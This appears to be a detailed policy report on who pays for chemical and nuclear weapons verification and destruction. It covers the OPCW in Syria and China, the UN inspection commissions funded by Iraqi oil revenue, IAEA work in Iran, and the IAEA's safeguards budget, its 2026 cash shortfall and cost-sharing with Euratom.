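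Donors also paid for verification in Syria. In December 2013, the EU's *Council Decision 2013/726/CFSP* provided money for inspection and verification through the OPCW's trust fund. Syria therefore departed much further from "possessor pays" than Russia, which had help with destruction but still received the OPCW's bills for verification.

It is unclear whether Syria still owes anything. The 2013 appeal for money from other states did not release Syria from its duty to pay under Article IV. In its budget decision for 2026–2027, the OPCW urges states with overdue reimbursements to pay immediately but does not name them.

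### Syria after December 2024

After Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024, the OPCW began planning a larger mission. Its inspectors could now try to establish what his government had left out of its declarations, and investigate chemical attacks with the new authorities' cooperation. Most of this work is verification, but if the inspectors find weapons, someone will also have to pay to destroy them.

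The work requires experienced staff for several years, and it is hard to keep them on irregular donations. Non-routine missions, the category that would include Syria, already took up 820 of the OPCW's 3,530 inspector-days in 2024, or 23 percent, according to its annual report (OPCW 2025). In July 2025 Japan stressed the need to retain professional staff and asked how the Syrian missions would affect the overall budget.

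The members compromised. Voluntary contributions would remain the main source of money "insofar as sustainable", but the OPCW would also set up a Special Fund for the Syria Mission, with €438,498 for 2026. That amount came from the 2023 surplus, so all members are in effect paying for it, although none had to contribute more.

The sum is small, about half a percent of the OPCW's budget for 2026. Britain alone had given roughly nine times as much since Assad's fall. Under the members' terms, the OPCW may spend the fund only on Syria, only the full conference of members can replenish it, and any balance left when it closes goes back to the members unless they agree on another use. The members added that the fund arose from extraordinary circumstances and "does not create any precedent for the future".

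That reservation protects members from having to fund the next such mission through their compulsory contributions, but it also leaves the OPCW dependent on steady donations in the meantime. In March 2026 Japan gave about €110,000, equal to a quarter of the whole Special Fund, as Michii (2026) announced in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Michii Rokuichiro*. The members planned to reconsider in 2026 whether the mission needed more from the regular budget.

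### Japanese weapons in China

In 1945 the retreating Japanese army buried large numbers of chemical weapons in China or dumped them in rivers and lakes. Under the convention's separate rule for abandoned weapons, the state that left them must provide "all necessary financial, technical, expert, facility as well as other resources" for destroying them, and the state where they lie must provide "appropriate cooperation". *Abandoned Chemical Weapons (ACW) projects in China*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, reproduces the text. A special office in the Japanese government has run Japan's work on the weapons in China since April 1999.

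"Appropriate cooperation" can still be expensive. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Position Paper on the Chemical Weapons Abandoned by Japan in China* (2023) reports that Chinese experts have helped excavate, identify and recover weapons several hundred times, and that China has assisted with storage, transport and plant construction.

The rule also mentions only destruction. Evans found in 1997 that states disagreed over whether destruction included verification, and thought that China and Japan might have to settle the question between them. The question involves little money, because the OPCW spent 241 inspector-days on abandoned weapons in 2024, nearly all in China.

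The cost of destruction was almost impossible to predict. Evans collected estimates ranging from just over $0.9 billion for a plant and its utilities to nearly $90 billion for eliminating all the weapons. Nobody knew how many weapons there were, with Japan estimating 700,000 in Jilin province and China 1.8 million. Japan had spent $5.1 million on joint surveys by early 1997 and had budgeted another $2.75 million for the period to March 1998, so almost all of the spending was still to come.

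By the end of February 2026, Japan had declared 183,133 weapons and destroyed 149,378 of them, or 82 percent. This looks close to completion, but the total keeps rising:

| | End of 2024 | End of February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared by Japan | 153,665 | 183,133 | +29,468 |
| Destroyed | 118,620 | 149,378 | +30,758 |
| Remaining | 35,045 | 33,755 | −1,290 |

Japan destroyed nearly 31,000 weapons in 14 months, but the number awaiting destruction fell by only 1,290 because Japan declared almost as many more. At that pace, it could destroy the rest by mid-2027 if no more are found, but further finds seem likely.

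China complains that Japan has missed four deadlines, in 2007, 2012, 2016 and 2022, through "insufficient attention and inputs". Recent figures give this complaint some support. The OPCW attributes the record rate of destruction in 2024 to four large detonation chambers at Haerbaling, in Jilin, and to mobile plants in two other cities. If new equipment made that much difference, a shortage had probably been delaying the work.

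China also wants full information on the burial sites, a complaint that is harder for Japan to resolve with money. Evans notes that army procedure before the surrender included burning documents, so Japan may no longer have this information. China's demand that Japan deal with contaminated soil and water could also be costly.

The two governments agreed on a new plan in 2022, set out in the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons*. Most of its end-of-2027 deadlines apply to weapons that Japan had declared by the end of 2022. At several sites where weapons are still buried or under water, Japan has promised only its "best efforts" to recover them. Japan could therefore meet the main deadline and still have years of work ahead.

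### Does donor money reward violators?

One objection to paying for another state's disarmament is that it rewards the wrong government. India and the United States paid to destroy their own stockpiles, while Russia received new plants and Syria had its chemicals removed at no charge. In Russia, donors also paid for a gas pipeline, electrical substations and a railway bridge, which had uses beyond disarmament. Even the Government of Canada, which had committed up to C$1 billion to the Global Partnership, pointed out that the convention made Russia responsible for the costs.

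The argument for paying is that the weapons are dangerous until someone destroys them. GAO was particularly concerned about the small nerve-agent munitions at places like Shchuch'ye because thieves could steal them. In Syria, the chemicals were in the middle of a war. The convention makes Japan pay to destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China, where the foreign ministry counts more than 2,000 casualties from them since 1945. Many of those casualties must date from before the convention, but the case shows that a rule about who should pay does not get the work done quickly. Delay harms Japan less than it harms the people in China who live with the danger.

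"Violator" also describes some of these states better than others. Russia inherited most of its stockpile from the Soviet Union and declared it under a treaty it had joined voluntarily. Assad's government used chemical weapons, and it is hard to see how it deserved help. But governments probably don't decide whether to build a chemical arsenal based on who might pay to destroy it decades later.

A better objection is that donors may not get all the disarmament they pay for. Syria let other states pay to destroy its chemical weapons and still hid part of its programme. Charging Syria would probably not have helped, because a state that has to pay for every ton it declares has one more reason to declare less.

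The case for other states to pay was strong for Syria in 2013, because the alternative was to leave the weapons there while governments argued about money. It was weaker for Russia by 2006, when Moscow could plan to spend $640 million in a year and was still asking for help. Donors can also destroy the weapons first and recover some of the cost when the state is able to pay, much as the United Nations paid for inspections in Iraq from the country's oil revenue. Verification costs would be the easiest to recover, since they are smaller than destruction costs and the convention already has a formula for them.

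## Paying for special inspections in Iraq and Iran

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and the Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle the rest. UNSCOM had no member states of its own to charge. The Council decided that Iraq should pay, but took more than five years to secure a steady income from the country.

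### Inspecting before the money arrived

United Nations Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms for Iraq's disarmament in April 1991. Resolution 699, adopted that June, made Iraq "liable for the full costs" and encouraged other states to help in cash and in kind. The UN treated its own spending as an advance until Iraq paid.

Other governments gave little cash. Military Wiki, a volunteer-written site, puts the total at $2 million, citing a book by the Middle East scholar Tim Niblock. Help in kind was worth far more. Governments lent inspectors and aircraft, and Germany alone later recovered $24.5 million for services it had provided, including helicopter flights.

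The Council hoped to collect from Iraq by letting it sell some oil, which sanctions otherwise prohibited. Resolution 706 of August 1991 allowed sales of $1.6 billion over 180 days, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The money would go into a UN-controlled escrow account and pay for food and medicine, war compensation and the inspections. Iraq refused to sell on those terms, so the UN had no oil income from which to collect what Iraq owed.

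In October 1992 the Council adopted Resolution 778, which required governments to hand over Iraqi-owned oil on their territory, or money from Iraqi oil that buyers had paid for after 6 August 1990. The Council also urged states to contribute funds. The UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2008) explains that the UN promised to return all of this with interest once Iraqi exports resumed. The escrow account covered UNSCOM's costs from then on, so the inspections were in effect funded by a loan against future oil sales.

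### A fixed share of the oil money

Iraq finally accepted a version of the oil plan in May 1996. This version was based on the UN Security Council's *Resolution 986* (1995), which established the oil-for-food programme. Buyers paid directly into the escrow account, so Iraq never handled the money. Exports began in December 1996 and the first proceeds arrived the next month, almost six years after Resolution 687.

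The resolution allowed the UN to pay UNSCOM's "current operating costs" from the account but set no percentage. The auditors put the share for inspections at 0.751 percent. War compensation initially received 30 percent, about forty times as much, and humanitarian supplies received 66 percent. Another 2.2 percent paid for administration, and 1 percent repaid the states that had handed over frozen Iraqi assets.

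In December 1999 Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which took over UNSCOM's assets, debts and source of income. It also removed the limit on Iraq's oil exports, which had been $1 billion every 90 days at first and $5.256 billion every 180 days from June 1998.

Under this system, the inspectors' income was simply:

barrels sold × price per barrel × 0.00751

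The programme ran in phases of about six months. The UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2006) gives the volume and value of oil for each phase, and the other figures in this table are calculated from these. These calculated figures are slightly too high because the UN first set aside some of the proceeds for the pipeline through Turkey.

| Phase | Inspectors in Iraq | Barrels (million) | Average price | Inspection share ($ million) |
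|---|---|---|---|---|
| V (Nov 1998 – May 1999) | First three weeks only | 360.8 | $10.94 | 29.6 |
| VI (May – Dec 1999) | None | 389.6 | $19.00 | 55.6 |
| VIII (June – Dec 2000) | None | 375.7 | $25.46 | 71.8 |
| XIII (from Dec 2002) | Until 18 March 2003 | 169.6 | $26.02 | 33.1 |

Iraq sold 8 percent more oil in phase VI than in phase V, which on its own would have raised the inspection share by $2.4 million. The share rose by $26 million, and the other $23.6 million came from the higher oil price. This increase came after UNSCOM had withdrawn its inspectors in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. Iraq didn't let inspectors back in until November 2002.

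UNMOVIC was busiest in the months before the 2003 invasion, but its share then was less than half of what it had been in the second half of 2000, when it had nobody in Iraq to pay for. The formula yields about $482 million for inspections over the whole programme. About 72 percent of that came in phases VI to XII, during which inspectors worked in Iraq for about a week.

An official UN count gives nearly the same share. Sevan (2000), the head of the programme, told the Council in *Introductory statement* that $268.8 million of the $37.1 billion received by 1 December 2000 had gone to the two commissions. That is 0.72 percent, or 0.74 percent excluding the pipeline money.

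The inspectors still needed money between 1998 and 2002, because UNMOVIC had to recruit and train people who could leave for Iraq at short notice. But the cost of this readiness did not depend on the price of oil or on how much Iraq chose to pump. A budget based on workload, with the oil money as security, would have left less cash idle.

### What happened to the unspent money

At the end of 2004 the inspection account still held $345.9 million (United Nations, *Letter dated 20 June 2005 from the Secretary-General*, 2005). Iraq, which had a new government, had lobbied for months for everything left in the oil-for-food accounts, Leopold reported for Reuters in *UN to Transfer $200 mln to Iraq Development Fund* (2005). In June 2005 the Council sent $200 million to the Development Fund for Iraq, which held the country's oil revenue, and used another $20 million to pay Iraq's dues to the UN.

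The remaining balance was $121.1 million, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 2 November 2005 from the Secretary-General* (2005). Iraq asked the Council to use part of it to pay arrears to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Transfer of Funds from Monitoring Body Escrow Account* (2005) describes the payment of more than $2 million. The Council made similar payments to the UN and the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2007.

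UNMOVIC continued for four years after the invasion. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Iraq wanted it closed, and that UNMOVIC's account could keep it going for another decade. The newspaper said UNMOVIC's 47 professional staff cost about $1 million a year, which must be wrong, because that is only about $21,000 per person. The auditors recorded $22.6 million in administrative expenses for 2006 and 2007, so the correct figure was probably $1 million a month. At that rate, $121 million would indeed have lasted about ten years.

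The account held so much money that no government had to be persuaded to fund UNMOVIC each year, and critics couldn't close it by cutting off funds. Such funding is useful protection for inspectors whose findings are unpopular, but it also helped UNMOVIC continue at Iraq's expense after its work was over. The auditors had urged the Security Council to decide UNMOVIC's future, and the Council finally ended the mandate in June 2007 with Resolution 1762.

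Most of the remaining money then went back to Iraq. The Development Fund received $65.1 million during 2006 and 2007 and another $0.9 million in February 2008. With the $200 million from 2005, the total returned was $266 million, equal to about 55 percent of what the formula had yielded for inspections, though some of the money was interest. About $26 million more had gone toward Iraq's dues to international organisations.

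Germany did not get its $24.5 million until 2007. UN officials had disagreed for years over $579,268 of it, a debt for helicopter flights that dated from 1992. Resolution 986 covered the commission's "current" operating costs, and it was unclear whether flights from the early 1990s counted. Resolution 1762 settled the matter by instructing the Secretary-General to return contributions to states that asked for them. The states that had handed over frozen Iraqi assets had the last of their money back by June 2003 and were entitled to interest.

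In a letter that the United Nations (1999) circulated, Iraq protested that it had received no financial statements for the escrow account since December 1996, although Resolution 986 required the UN to keep it "fully informed". A state forced to pay for its own inspection has a fair claim to see how the money is spent. Sharing financial statements does little to hinder inspectors, provided that the statements don't reveal where the inspectors plan to go next.

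### Did borrowed staff make UNSCOM less independent?

Because UNSCOM started with so little money, it borrowed much of its staff from governments, which kept paying their salaries. Iraq accused it of spying for the United States, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's work to listen in on Iraqi military communications. Critics linked the reported spying to UNSCOM's use of borrowed staff. An inspector on loan will return to an employer who would like to know what he has seen and who decides on his next promotion. Most of the states best able to lend weapons experts were rich Western ones, and several of them had just fought Iraq.

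UNSCOM's defenders replied that it had no real alternative. Few people outside governments knew how to dismantle a missile programme or recognise a disguised biological weapons plant, and in 1991 the commission couldn't have paid them anyway. It also needed aircraft and intelligence that it couldn't have bought with any budget of its own.

That is convincing for 1991 but less so for 1997. The formula gave UNSCOM around $16 million in each of the programme's first three phases, or $32 million a year. UNMOVIC's 47 professional staff later cost about $11 million a year, so UNSCOM could probably have put much of its staff on UN contracts once the oil money arrived. The comparison is rough, because UNMOVIC was by then running no inspections in Iraq. The Council made the change only in 1999, when it required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants. The UN Charter forbids such staff to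 take instructions from any government.

UNMOVIC still depended on governments even though the UN paid its inspectors' salaries. In 2003 American and French aircraft flew surveillance missions for it. When the commission closed, the UN Security Council (2007) wanted its sensitive equipment disposed of in consultation with whoever had sold or donated it. A UN contract would not by itself have stopped an inspector from passing information to an intelligence service, but it did remove the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a government with its own plans for Iraq also employed the inspector.

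### The nuclear deals with Iran

Iran's case differed because the IAEA was already inspecting there under an ordinary safeguards agreement. In November 2013 Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear programme in an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The deal called for much more frequent checks, including daily access to enrichment plants, where Iran raises the concentration of the uranium isotope used in reactors and bombs. In January 2014 the IAEA estimated that it would need about €5.5 million in voluntary contributions for the first six months.

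The final deal of 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was to last much longer. The IAEA estimated that verifying it would cost €9.2 million a year, including the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places. Voluntary contributions covered the cost at first, and the members later moved part of it into the regular budget, which they all fund. For 2018 the agency needed €4.0 million from donors, leaving €5.2 million, or 57 percent, to the regular budget.

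Donors included the United States and Canada, though Canada was not a party to either deal. By May 2018 the IAEA had €9.4 million in voluntary funds for 2018 and later years, more than twice what it needed for 2018. The United States left the deal that month, but inspections continued. Iran did far more damage to them in 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

The Council never made Iran liable for these costs as it had Iraq. Iran had negotiated its limits and could abandon them, so charging it for the inspections would have added another issue to negotiate. The cost of inspections was also small for the governments that wanted the deal. In the second half of 2000, Iraq's oil revenue had provided $72 million for inspectors, although none were in the country. That was several times what the IAEA needed for a full year in Iran.

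### After the strikes of June 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. That September the UN sanctions lifted by the 2015 deal came back into force, after Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause allowing it. The earlier Security Council resolutions also returned, which require Iran to suspend enrichment and the IAEA to check that it has.

The Director General of the IAEA (2026) told its Board in June 2026 that inspectors had been unable to visit any of Iran's bombed facilities for almost a year. They had last verified Iran's 440 kg of highly enriched uranium before the strikes. Renewed fighting stopped all field work in Iran in February 2026, and it resumed only shortly before he spoke, with a routine inspection of the Bushehr power reactor.

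He described a lack of access, which donors can't fix with money. An inspection like the one at Bushehr is ordinary safeguards work, so the regular budget has to cover it. Inspectors could no longer carry out most of the extra checks that voluntary contributions had helped to fund, first because Iran had withdrawn its cooperation and then because the facilities were damaged or closed to them. The agency still has to keep its Iran inspectors on the payroll, because it will need their knowledge of the country if they return.

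The Director General said that the agency was ready to verify a new agreement. The first year of verification would probably cost more than the 2015 figure of €9.2 million, even before inflation. In 2015 the inspectors knew how much declared material Iran had and where it was. Under a new agreement they would have to establish both again, partly in the ruins of bombed buildings.

### Speed, reliability and independence

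Both missions began before their funding was settled. UNSCOM started with UN advances and what governments would lend it, and the IAEA sent more inspectors to a country where it already had some. The share of Iraqi oil revenue came far too slowly to start UNSCOM's work, although it could have repaid the advances, as it eventually did for Germany. Voluntary contributions suited the Iran mission because the first bill was only a few million euros and the governments behind the deal wanted it to succeed.

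Once running, the oil share needed no appeals or annual vote, but it depended on Iraq exporting oil. Iraq stopped exporting on 1 December 2000 in a dispute over pricing. Sevan estimated that this cost the programme about $500 million in the five days before the phase ended. The inspectors' share would have been $3.8 million, which they could easily spare because their account had grown during two years without inspections. A similar stoppage in 1997, when the reserves were small, would have been more serious. In Iran the donors were dependable, and moving more than half of the annual cost to the regular budget limited the damage if one dropped out.

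The share of Iraq's oil revenue was better designed to protect the inspectors' independence than donor funding was. Iraq supplied the money but couldn't direct it, and no donor could threaten to withhold it. UNSCOM's trouble came from the in-kind help it had accepted before the oil money was available and kept using afterwards. The IAEA avoided most of this trouble in Iran because its own staff did the inspecting, regardless of who had topped up the budget.

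## Nuclear safeguards paid for by all IAEA members

The IAEA's regular budget, which took over more than half of the agency's extra costs in Iran, also pays for its ordinary inspections around the world. All 180 members contribute, including those without reactors, mainly according to the size of their economies. The agency does not bill members separately for inspecting their reactors, however many they have.

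### The cost clauses

Article XIV of the IAEA's Statute, the agency's founding treaty, classes the cost of safeguards as an administrative expense, alongside meetings and most headquarters staff. All members share administrative expenses, and the General Conference, their annual meeting, sets each member's share by the same principles the United Nations uses for its own members. By contrast, the 1988 Soviet proposal on chemical weapons classed inspections on a state's territory as operational expenses.

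States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sign a standard safeguards agreement with the agency, known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 15 divides the costs. If the state is an IAEA member, each side bears its own expenses, so the agency pays its inspectors and the state pays for its own record-keeping and escorts. There are two exceptions for extra work:

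- If inspectors ask for additional measurements or samples, the agency pays for them.
- If a specific request from the agency causes the state or a company extraordinary expenses, the agency reimburses them, but only if it agreed to do so beforehand.

The IAEA pays when an inspector wants another sample from a drum of uranium powder. If a special check would stop a production line, the operator should get a promise of compensation before stopping it.

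A state outside the IAEA must reimburse the full cost of its safeguards. That is stricter than the OPCW's formula, which recovered about a quarter of the cost of inspecting weapons sites in 2001. But few states with nuclear facilities are outside the agency. In its 2026 budget, the IAEA expects to recover €1.5 million under safeguards agreements, less than 1 percent of what it spends on verification.

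### Dividing the bill for 2026

Interest and travel rebates cover €3.1 million of the €442.1 million regular budget for 2026, which leaves €439.0 million for the members. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States’ Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) splits this into a safeguards component of €172.4 million and another €266.6 million for everything else. (The agency collects part of the money in dollars, and these totals count a dollar as a euro.)

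The agency derives each member's base rate from the UN scale. The largest payer, the United States, has a fixed rate of 25 percent, compared with 22 percent at the UN. The 21 members on the UN minimum each pay 0.001 percent. The agency multiplies everyone else's UN share by 0.96196 so that the rates add up to 100 percent. The extra three points cost the United States about €13 million a year and reduce the contributions of members such as Japan and Germany by roughly 4 percent.

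Members pay their base rate on the larger, non-safeguards component of the budget. The least developed countries get a discount on the safeguards component, and 32 mostly rich members make up the difference. The table shows how the bill is calculated for the United States and for Bangladesh, whose 0.01 percent share of the UN budget is the maximum for a least developed country.

| Step | United States | Bangladesh |
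|---|---|---|
| UN share | 22% | 0.010% |
| IAEA base rate | 25% | 0.010% × 0.96196 = 0.00962% |
| Other programmes: rate × €266,553,332 | €66,638,333 | €25,641 |
| Safeguards: rate × €172,419,869 | €43,104,967 | €16,586 |
| Adjustment on safeguards | A small surcharge | 12% discount: −€1,990 |
| Total, before rounding of rates | €109.7 million plus the surcharge | €40,237 |

The discount saves Bangladesh about €2,000. The surcharge is also small. If all 44 countries that the UN classes as least developed were IAEA members paying the maximum rate, their discounts would total about €88,000, and the 32 members would share that cost.

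### Fifty years of relief

The discount used to matter more. When the NPT entered into force in 1970, the agency had to prepare for inspections in every member state without nuclear weapons. Most of these states were developing countries, and Mayhew and Kirsten describe how members agreed in 1971 to spare them part of the cost, an arrangement the agency calls "shielding". By the late 1970s safeguards had become the agency's largest programme.

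The members began to phase out the relief in 2006. They sorted the shielded states into four groups by income per head and raised each group's payments in yearly steps. The richest group had seven years to reach the full rate, the next two had 12 and 17, and the least developed countries had 25. The first three periods ended in 2012, 2019 and 2024. The least developed countries paid 88 percent of their base rate for safeguards in 2026 and should reach 100 percent in 2032.

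The IAEA still lists 122 members as "shielded", but those in the second and third categories now pay in full. Contributions therefore follow an ordinary UN-style scale, under which poor countries pay little because their base rates are low.

### Who pays and who gets inspected

Neither component depends on how much nuclear material a member has. The next table adds four more members, with base rates calculated the same way, and leaves out the surcharge.

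| Member | Base rate | Payment for safeguards (€ million) | What the agency can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0% | 43.1 | Civil facilities on a list the government offers |
| China | 19.2% | 33.2 | Civil facilities on a list the government offers |
| Japan | 6.7% | 11.5 | All nuclear material, including a large plant for separating plutonium |
| Canada | 2.4% | 4.2 | All nuclear material, including reactors that refuel while running |
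| South Korea | 2.3% | 3.9 | All nuclear material |
| Bangladesh | 0.01% | 0.015 | All nuclear material |

The NPT doesn't oblige the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to accept inspections. They have offered some of their civil facilities for inspection, but the agency visits only a few. Other governments would learn little from checks that the United States has not diverted reactor fuel to bombs, since it already has thousands of warheads. Yet the five states together pay about 54 percent of the safeguards component, or €93 million.

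Japan and Canada are in the opposite position. Their industries need far more inspection than those of most members, and they pay 9 percent of the bill between them. The agency gives its full report on each year's inspections only to governments, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much effort each country receives for its money. (In the European Union, the agency also shares the work with Euratom's own inspectors.)

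A state pays very little of the cost of any extra inspections it requires. If Canada opened a plant that cost the agency another €1 million a year to inspect, and members raised the budget to match, Canada would pay about €24,000 of it and the other members would pay the rest.

This arrangement is fairer to the largest contributors than it appears, because they are paying for assurance about other countries. The United States, China and South Korea all want to know that Japan's plutonium stays in civil use. Charging a fee for each inspection would shift the cost to the states that have agreed to give up nuclear weapons, and the states that kept them would pay almost nothing.

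### More to inspect on a flat budget

The agency applies safeguards at well over a thousand facilities and other locations. According to its budget, the number of facilities and the amount of nuclear material are at record levels, and governments' plans to triple nuclear power would raise them much further. The agency can't refuse to inspect a new reactor in a country that has signed the standard agreement.

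The verification budget was €131.0 million in 2014, according to Mayhew and Kirsten. The 2026 budget of €171.4 million is 31 percent higher, which roughly matches the rise in consumer prices in the euro area. So the inspectorate has about the same purchasing power as it did 12 years ago, but more to inspect. Verification's share of the regular budget has also barely changed, rising from 38 percent to 39 percent. One reason may be that the hardest part of the budget talks is usually balancing safety and safeguards against the promotion of nuclear technology, which many developing countries value more.

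If costs rise by 3.8 percent a year, as the secretariat estimates, the freeze cuts verification's purchasing power by about €6.5 million in 2026 and €13.3 million in 2027. The total is more than the €18.2 million the whole agency plans to spend on travel in 2026.

The agency carries out almost 3,000 verification activities in the field each year at an average cost of about €57,000, so €6.5 million pays for about 114 of them. But the agency would have to cancel far more than 114 to save that amount, because salaries and benefits take up 74 percent of its operational budget.

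The alternative is to ask donors to fund work that the regular budget doesn't cover. The agency listed €78.5 million of such planned work in 2020 and €187.6 million by 2026, while its operational regular budget grew by only 16 percent. These amounts are requests, and donors may not meet them in full.

Verification accounts for €51.3 million of the 2026 list, or 23 percent of the cost of all the verification work the agency wants to do. The list includes most new safeguards equipment but no inspections, which the regular budget must cover. That rule protects inspections from depending on donors. For nuclear security, the guarding of material against theft and sabotage, members chose a voluntary fund in 2002, and the agency now looks to donors for 85 percent of the cost.

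### The cash crisis of 2026

The IAEA relies on members' payments to fund its approved budget. The United States and China owe 45 percent of that budget and have increasingly paid late, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (The Korea Times, 2026), by John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two heads of the agency, and John Carlson. If every other member paid in full on 1 January and those two paid nothing, the agency would run out of money around 20 July, assuming even spending and no reserves.

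Something similar had happened in 2023, when members owed more than €200 million and 44 percent of them were in arrears. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that in a month he would be unable to pay salaries "or for the lights" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*). He knew of only one similar crisis, in 1995. Payments then picked up, and the agency had enough cash throughout 2024.

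The problem had returned by November 2025, when the EU (2025) referred to a "serious liquidity situation" and pointed out that all EU members had paid. The agency ended the year with €124.2 million in unpaid contributions. In June 2026 Grossi told the Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, that the IAEA could cover operations only until mid-August. According to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026), more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid for the year. Grossi also warned that without significant payments the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations, which include safeguards.

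The agency did not shut down in mid-August. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr reactor from 12 to 15 September. In November the agency said it was ready to resume its other work in Iran at short notice. It is unclear which payments or savings kept it running. Tilemann and Carlson still described the situation as a crisis in September. They mention rescheduled and cancelled activities as an effect of financial uncertainty but give no examples from 2026, and one visit to Bushehr can't show whether the agency postponed inspections elsewhere.

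The late payments were probably not a protest against safeguards, because the same two governments were also behind on their payments to the United Nations. The Straits Times' *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026) reported that in July the United States owed the UN about $2 billion and China owed $430 million, and that the UN expected to run out of cash at the end of August.

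The IAEA has little protection against late payment. A member can lose its vote once it is more than two years behind, but two years of American contributions come to about €219 million, or half the agency's annual budget. The threat of losing a vote may deter a permanent default, but it does not deter a six-month delay, which is enough to stop the agency paying its inspectors.

A larger reserve would help more. The secretariat has proposed raising the Working Capital Fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the EU (2026) supports this. That would be about €37 million, enough to cover one month's spending, or 30 percent of the contributions unpaid at the end of 2025. Members still have to discuss the details in 2027.

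### The case for holding the budget down

Tilemann and Carlson trace zero budget growth to the Geneva Group, in which the main Western contributors have coordinated their positions on UN budgets since the 1960s. The group began pressing for zero real growth in the 1980s and later for zero nominal growth.

The largest contributors reasonably worry that members who pay little have hardly any reason to resist new programmes. Each of the 21 members on the minimum rate pays at most €4,400 a year and has the same vote in the General Conference as the United States. A budget ceiling is a crude defence, but it forces the secretariat to choose between programmes and look for savings. The secretariat found €4.4 million in efficiencies for 2026–2027 and has begun to contain the cost of health insurance for retired staff, for which it has an unfunded liability of €409 million.

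The secretariat's 3.8 percent estimate of its rising costs is also open to question. About 2 percent is expected inflation, and the other 1.8 percent is a "correction factor". If only inflation were counted, the loss to verification in 2026 would be €3.4 million instead of €6.5 million.

Grossi has shown some sympathy for the largest contributor, the United States. In August 2026, while campaigning to become UN Secretary-General, he said that he did not find its withholding of UN contributions "illogical", given its doubts about the institution, but insisted that the contributions were an obligation. TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors* also quotes him as saying that the other large contributors privately agree with much of the American criticism.

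But the €4.4 million saved is less than a tenth of the €51 million that the freeze removed from the proposed budget for the two years. The EU warned that repeated freezes amount to real cuts and can't continue without affecting the agency's work, but then accepted the frozen budget for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus". Tilemann and Carlson want governments to judge each UN body by its tasks instead of applying one rule to all of them.

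The same reasoning applies within the IAEA. Members can choose to do less to promote nuclear technology, but the safeguards workload follows from agreements they have already signed, so a budget freeze should not treat both alike. A bigger budget would have given inspectors more to work with once the money arrived, though it would not have prevented the cash crisis, since the late payers would have owed more as well. The cost would have been modest. Restoring the full 3.8 percent for verification alone in 2026 would have cost the United States about €1.6 million and Bangladesh about €550.

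## Sharing costs between the IAEA and regional or national inspectorates

An inspectorate on a frozen budget can do more by sharing work with another that already visits the same plants. In the European Union, the IAEA shares inspection work with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has its own inspectors and laboratories. Argentina and Brazil run a joint inspectorate, and Japan has a national one. These arrangements save the IAEA labour, but it has to decide how far to trust results it didn't produce.

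### Why two inspectorates visit European plants

Euratom's founding treaty is more than a decade older than the NPT. Under it, Euratom keeps accounts of nuclear material, inspects plants and can impose sanctions. When the NPT obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, Euratom's members insisted that the new inspections leave their existing rights and obligations intact.

INFCIRC/193, a 1973 agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and seven Euratom member states, commits both organizations to avoid "unnecessary duplication" (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark, the Federal Republic of Germany...*, 1973). It also commits the IAEA to check Euratom's findings with its own measurements.

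The cost clause in Euratom's safeguards agreement with the IAEA is the standard one with Euratom added, so each party pays for its own work. European taxpayers therefore fund Euratom's inspectors through the EU and partly fund the IAEA's through their governments' contributions.

A protocol to the agreement divides the work:

- **Accounts.** Plant operators report to Euratom, which checks the figures and sends the IAEA a monthly record of changes.
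- **Planning.** Euratom schedules its inspections in cooperation with the IAEA and tells it in advance what there will be to inspect, so that the IAEA can decide whether to attend.
- **Inspection.** IAEA inspectors come at the same time as Euratom's and watch them work, if watching is enough for the IAEA's purposes. They can do more if the two bodies have agreed on it beforehand, or if something urgent comes up.
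- **Samples.** Both bodies normally take their samples together, from the same randomly chosen batches.
- **Data.** Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers from inspections that the IAEA attended, and its inspection reports from the others.

The protocol also caps the IAEA's routine inspection effort at each plant, as long as Euratom keeps up its own inspections and reports. If Euratom cut its inspections to save money, the cap would no longer apply and the IAEA might have to send more people. The IAEA's savings thus depend partly on Euratom's budget.

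### From watching to taking turns

Observing another inspector's work takes about as long as doing it. At some plants the IAEA and Euratom formed joint teams instead, but both still had to send staff. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA officials, describe the resulting duplication in *Safeguards in the European Union*. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis in Euratom countries. They assume that Euratom took at least as many, and estimate that half the total would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

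In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on the New Partnership Approach, which ended their two earlier arrangements. Its main rule was "one job, one person", meaning that if a task needs one inspector, only one of the two bodies sends someone. Quality checks allow both to use the result. They also agreed to use common instruments, share laboratory capacity and cooperate on training and research.

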